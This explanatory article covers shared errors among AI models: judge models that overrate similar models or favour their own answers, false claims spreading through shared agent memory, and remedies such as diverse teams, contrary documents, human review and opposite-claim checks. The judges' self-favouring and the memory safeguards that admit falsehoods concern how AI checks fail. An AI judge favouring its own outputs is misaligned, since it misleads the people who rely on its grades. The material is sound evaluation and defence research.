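Some teams use a judge model to choose between answers, but a judge that shares an error will approve it. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it passed wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models because it failed their right answers to questions it got wrong. The overrating was worst for models from the judge's own developer.

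Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). The correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across the judges. Controlling for the models' accuracy reduced this to 0.35–0.65, depending on the judge. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove the bias toward similar models if the judge and the model it marks make similar mistakes.

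Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a model judge from favouring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly weakened this preference. The judges seem to respond to the content or style of the answers, which hiding the name doesn't change.

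However, *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that leading models favoured their own families when grading answers. Child-safety grading doesn't depend on recalling obscure facts, so judges may share fewer errors with the models they grade.

### Errors in a shared record

Agents that work together for long periods often keep shared notes, which later agents read as established fact. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of a single false claim like an infection. In each round, every agent that repeats the claim has a probability $b$ of passing it to each agent that reads its output. An agent that reads $d$ such agents therefore adopts the claim in that round with probability

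$$1-(1-b)^d .$$

If $b$ is only 10%, an agent that reads five others has a 41% chance of picking up the falsehood in one round and a 79% chance over three rounds.

A long conversation is a simple kind of shared record. In the HalluHard tests, some models repeated their own incorrect references from earlier turns much more often than others did.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that requiring two sources before a claim enters the record can fail as a safeguard. Whether a claim got in depended more on the form of the second source than on whether the claim was true, even when the second source was a perfect copy of the first. Checks for agreement, consistency and authoritative sources each let some falsehoods through. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording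 where each claim came from. A later agent could then at least recognise that five notes repeat one original mistake.

### Which remedies remove shared errors

Using models from different developers removes some shared errors, but fewer than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. If two checkers accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept a false claim with probability

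$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the second developer's model accepts 25% of false claims, the share is 9.5%, and most of the benefit disappears.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations in this example, which are averages for pairs of open models from the same family and from different families. They used two methods to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. When the paired models came from different families rather than the same one, the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

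Selecting models by how differently they behave works slightly better. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models' responses to everyday prompts by testing how well pairs of responses compressed together, since texts with more in common compress better. The most diverse five-model teams gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from teams with equally accurate members.

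Most teams would gain more from better members than from more diverse ones. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of three weak ones averaged 75.6%, and mixed teams fell in between. Chen tested every three-model combination from the group of 15 on a hard benchmark. A majority vote was on average ten points less accurate than the team's best member, because weaker models outvoted the strong one. But when the models were of similar quality, Chen found that a diverse team beat repeated answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on one benchmark. In *The Cost of Consensus*, mixed debate teams did worse than the better of the two same-model teams in six of eight tests.

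Having the agents answer before they see one another's work prevents conformity, but they can still vote for the same wrong answer if they share the same errors. It also preserves disagreement that a debate ending in consensus would hide. Giving copies of one model different instructions doesn't seem to be a substitute for real variety. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) assigned different strategies to different attempts at competition mathematics problems, but this did not help.

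New evidence can correct an error that all the agents share. *Unanimously Wrong* tested this by searching for documents that contradicted a unanimous medical answer and asking the question again. This overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate, without new documents, overturned none of 746 unanimous answers.

But of 100 unanimous answers on MedQA, about 87 are right and 13 are wrong. At these rates, the contrary documents would overturn two to four of the wrong answers and three to five of the right ones. When an answer is overturned, it is therefore better to abstain or investigate than to switch to the new answer.

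Like documents, outside tools such as a calculator or a register of court decisions help because they don't inherit mistakes from the models' training text. But agents that search separately with the same search engine may all read the same faulty page, so their searches aren't fully independent.

Human review is usually the last step, and the form that takes the least work sends a person only the claims on which the agents disagree. In the worked example with half the errors shared, a perfect reviewer would check the 27% of questions on which the three agents disagreed and correct every mistake. The error rate would fall only from 13.1% to 10.1%, because all three agents agreed on the remaining wrong answers. With independent errors, the same policy would reduce it from 10.4% to 0.8%.

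A reviewer therefore also needs to see some of the answers the models agree on. In the example, about one in seven of these is wrong, so even a small random sample would reveal the problem. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find the agreed claims most likely to be false. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim but only about 0.65 on new ones.

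They also propose a check that needs no human, which is to ask the models about the opposite claim too. If two models both accept that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and also that it is smaller, they must share an error. Depending on the dataset, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair had accepted in their written answers. It missed the rest because both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.
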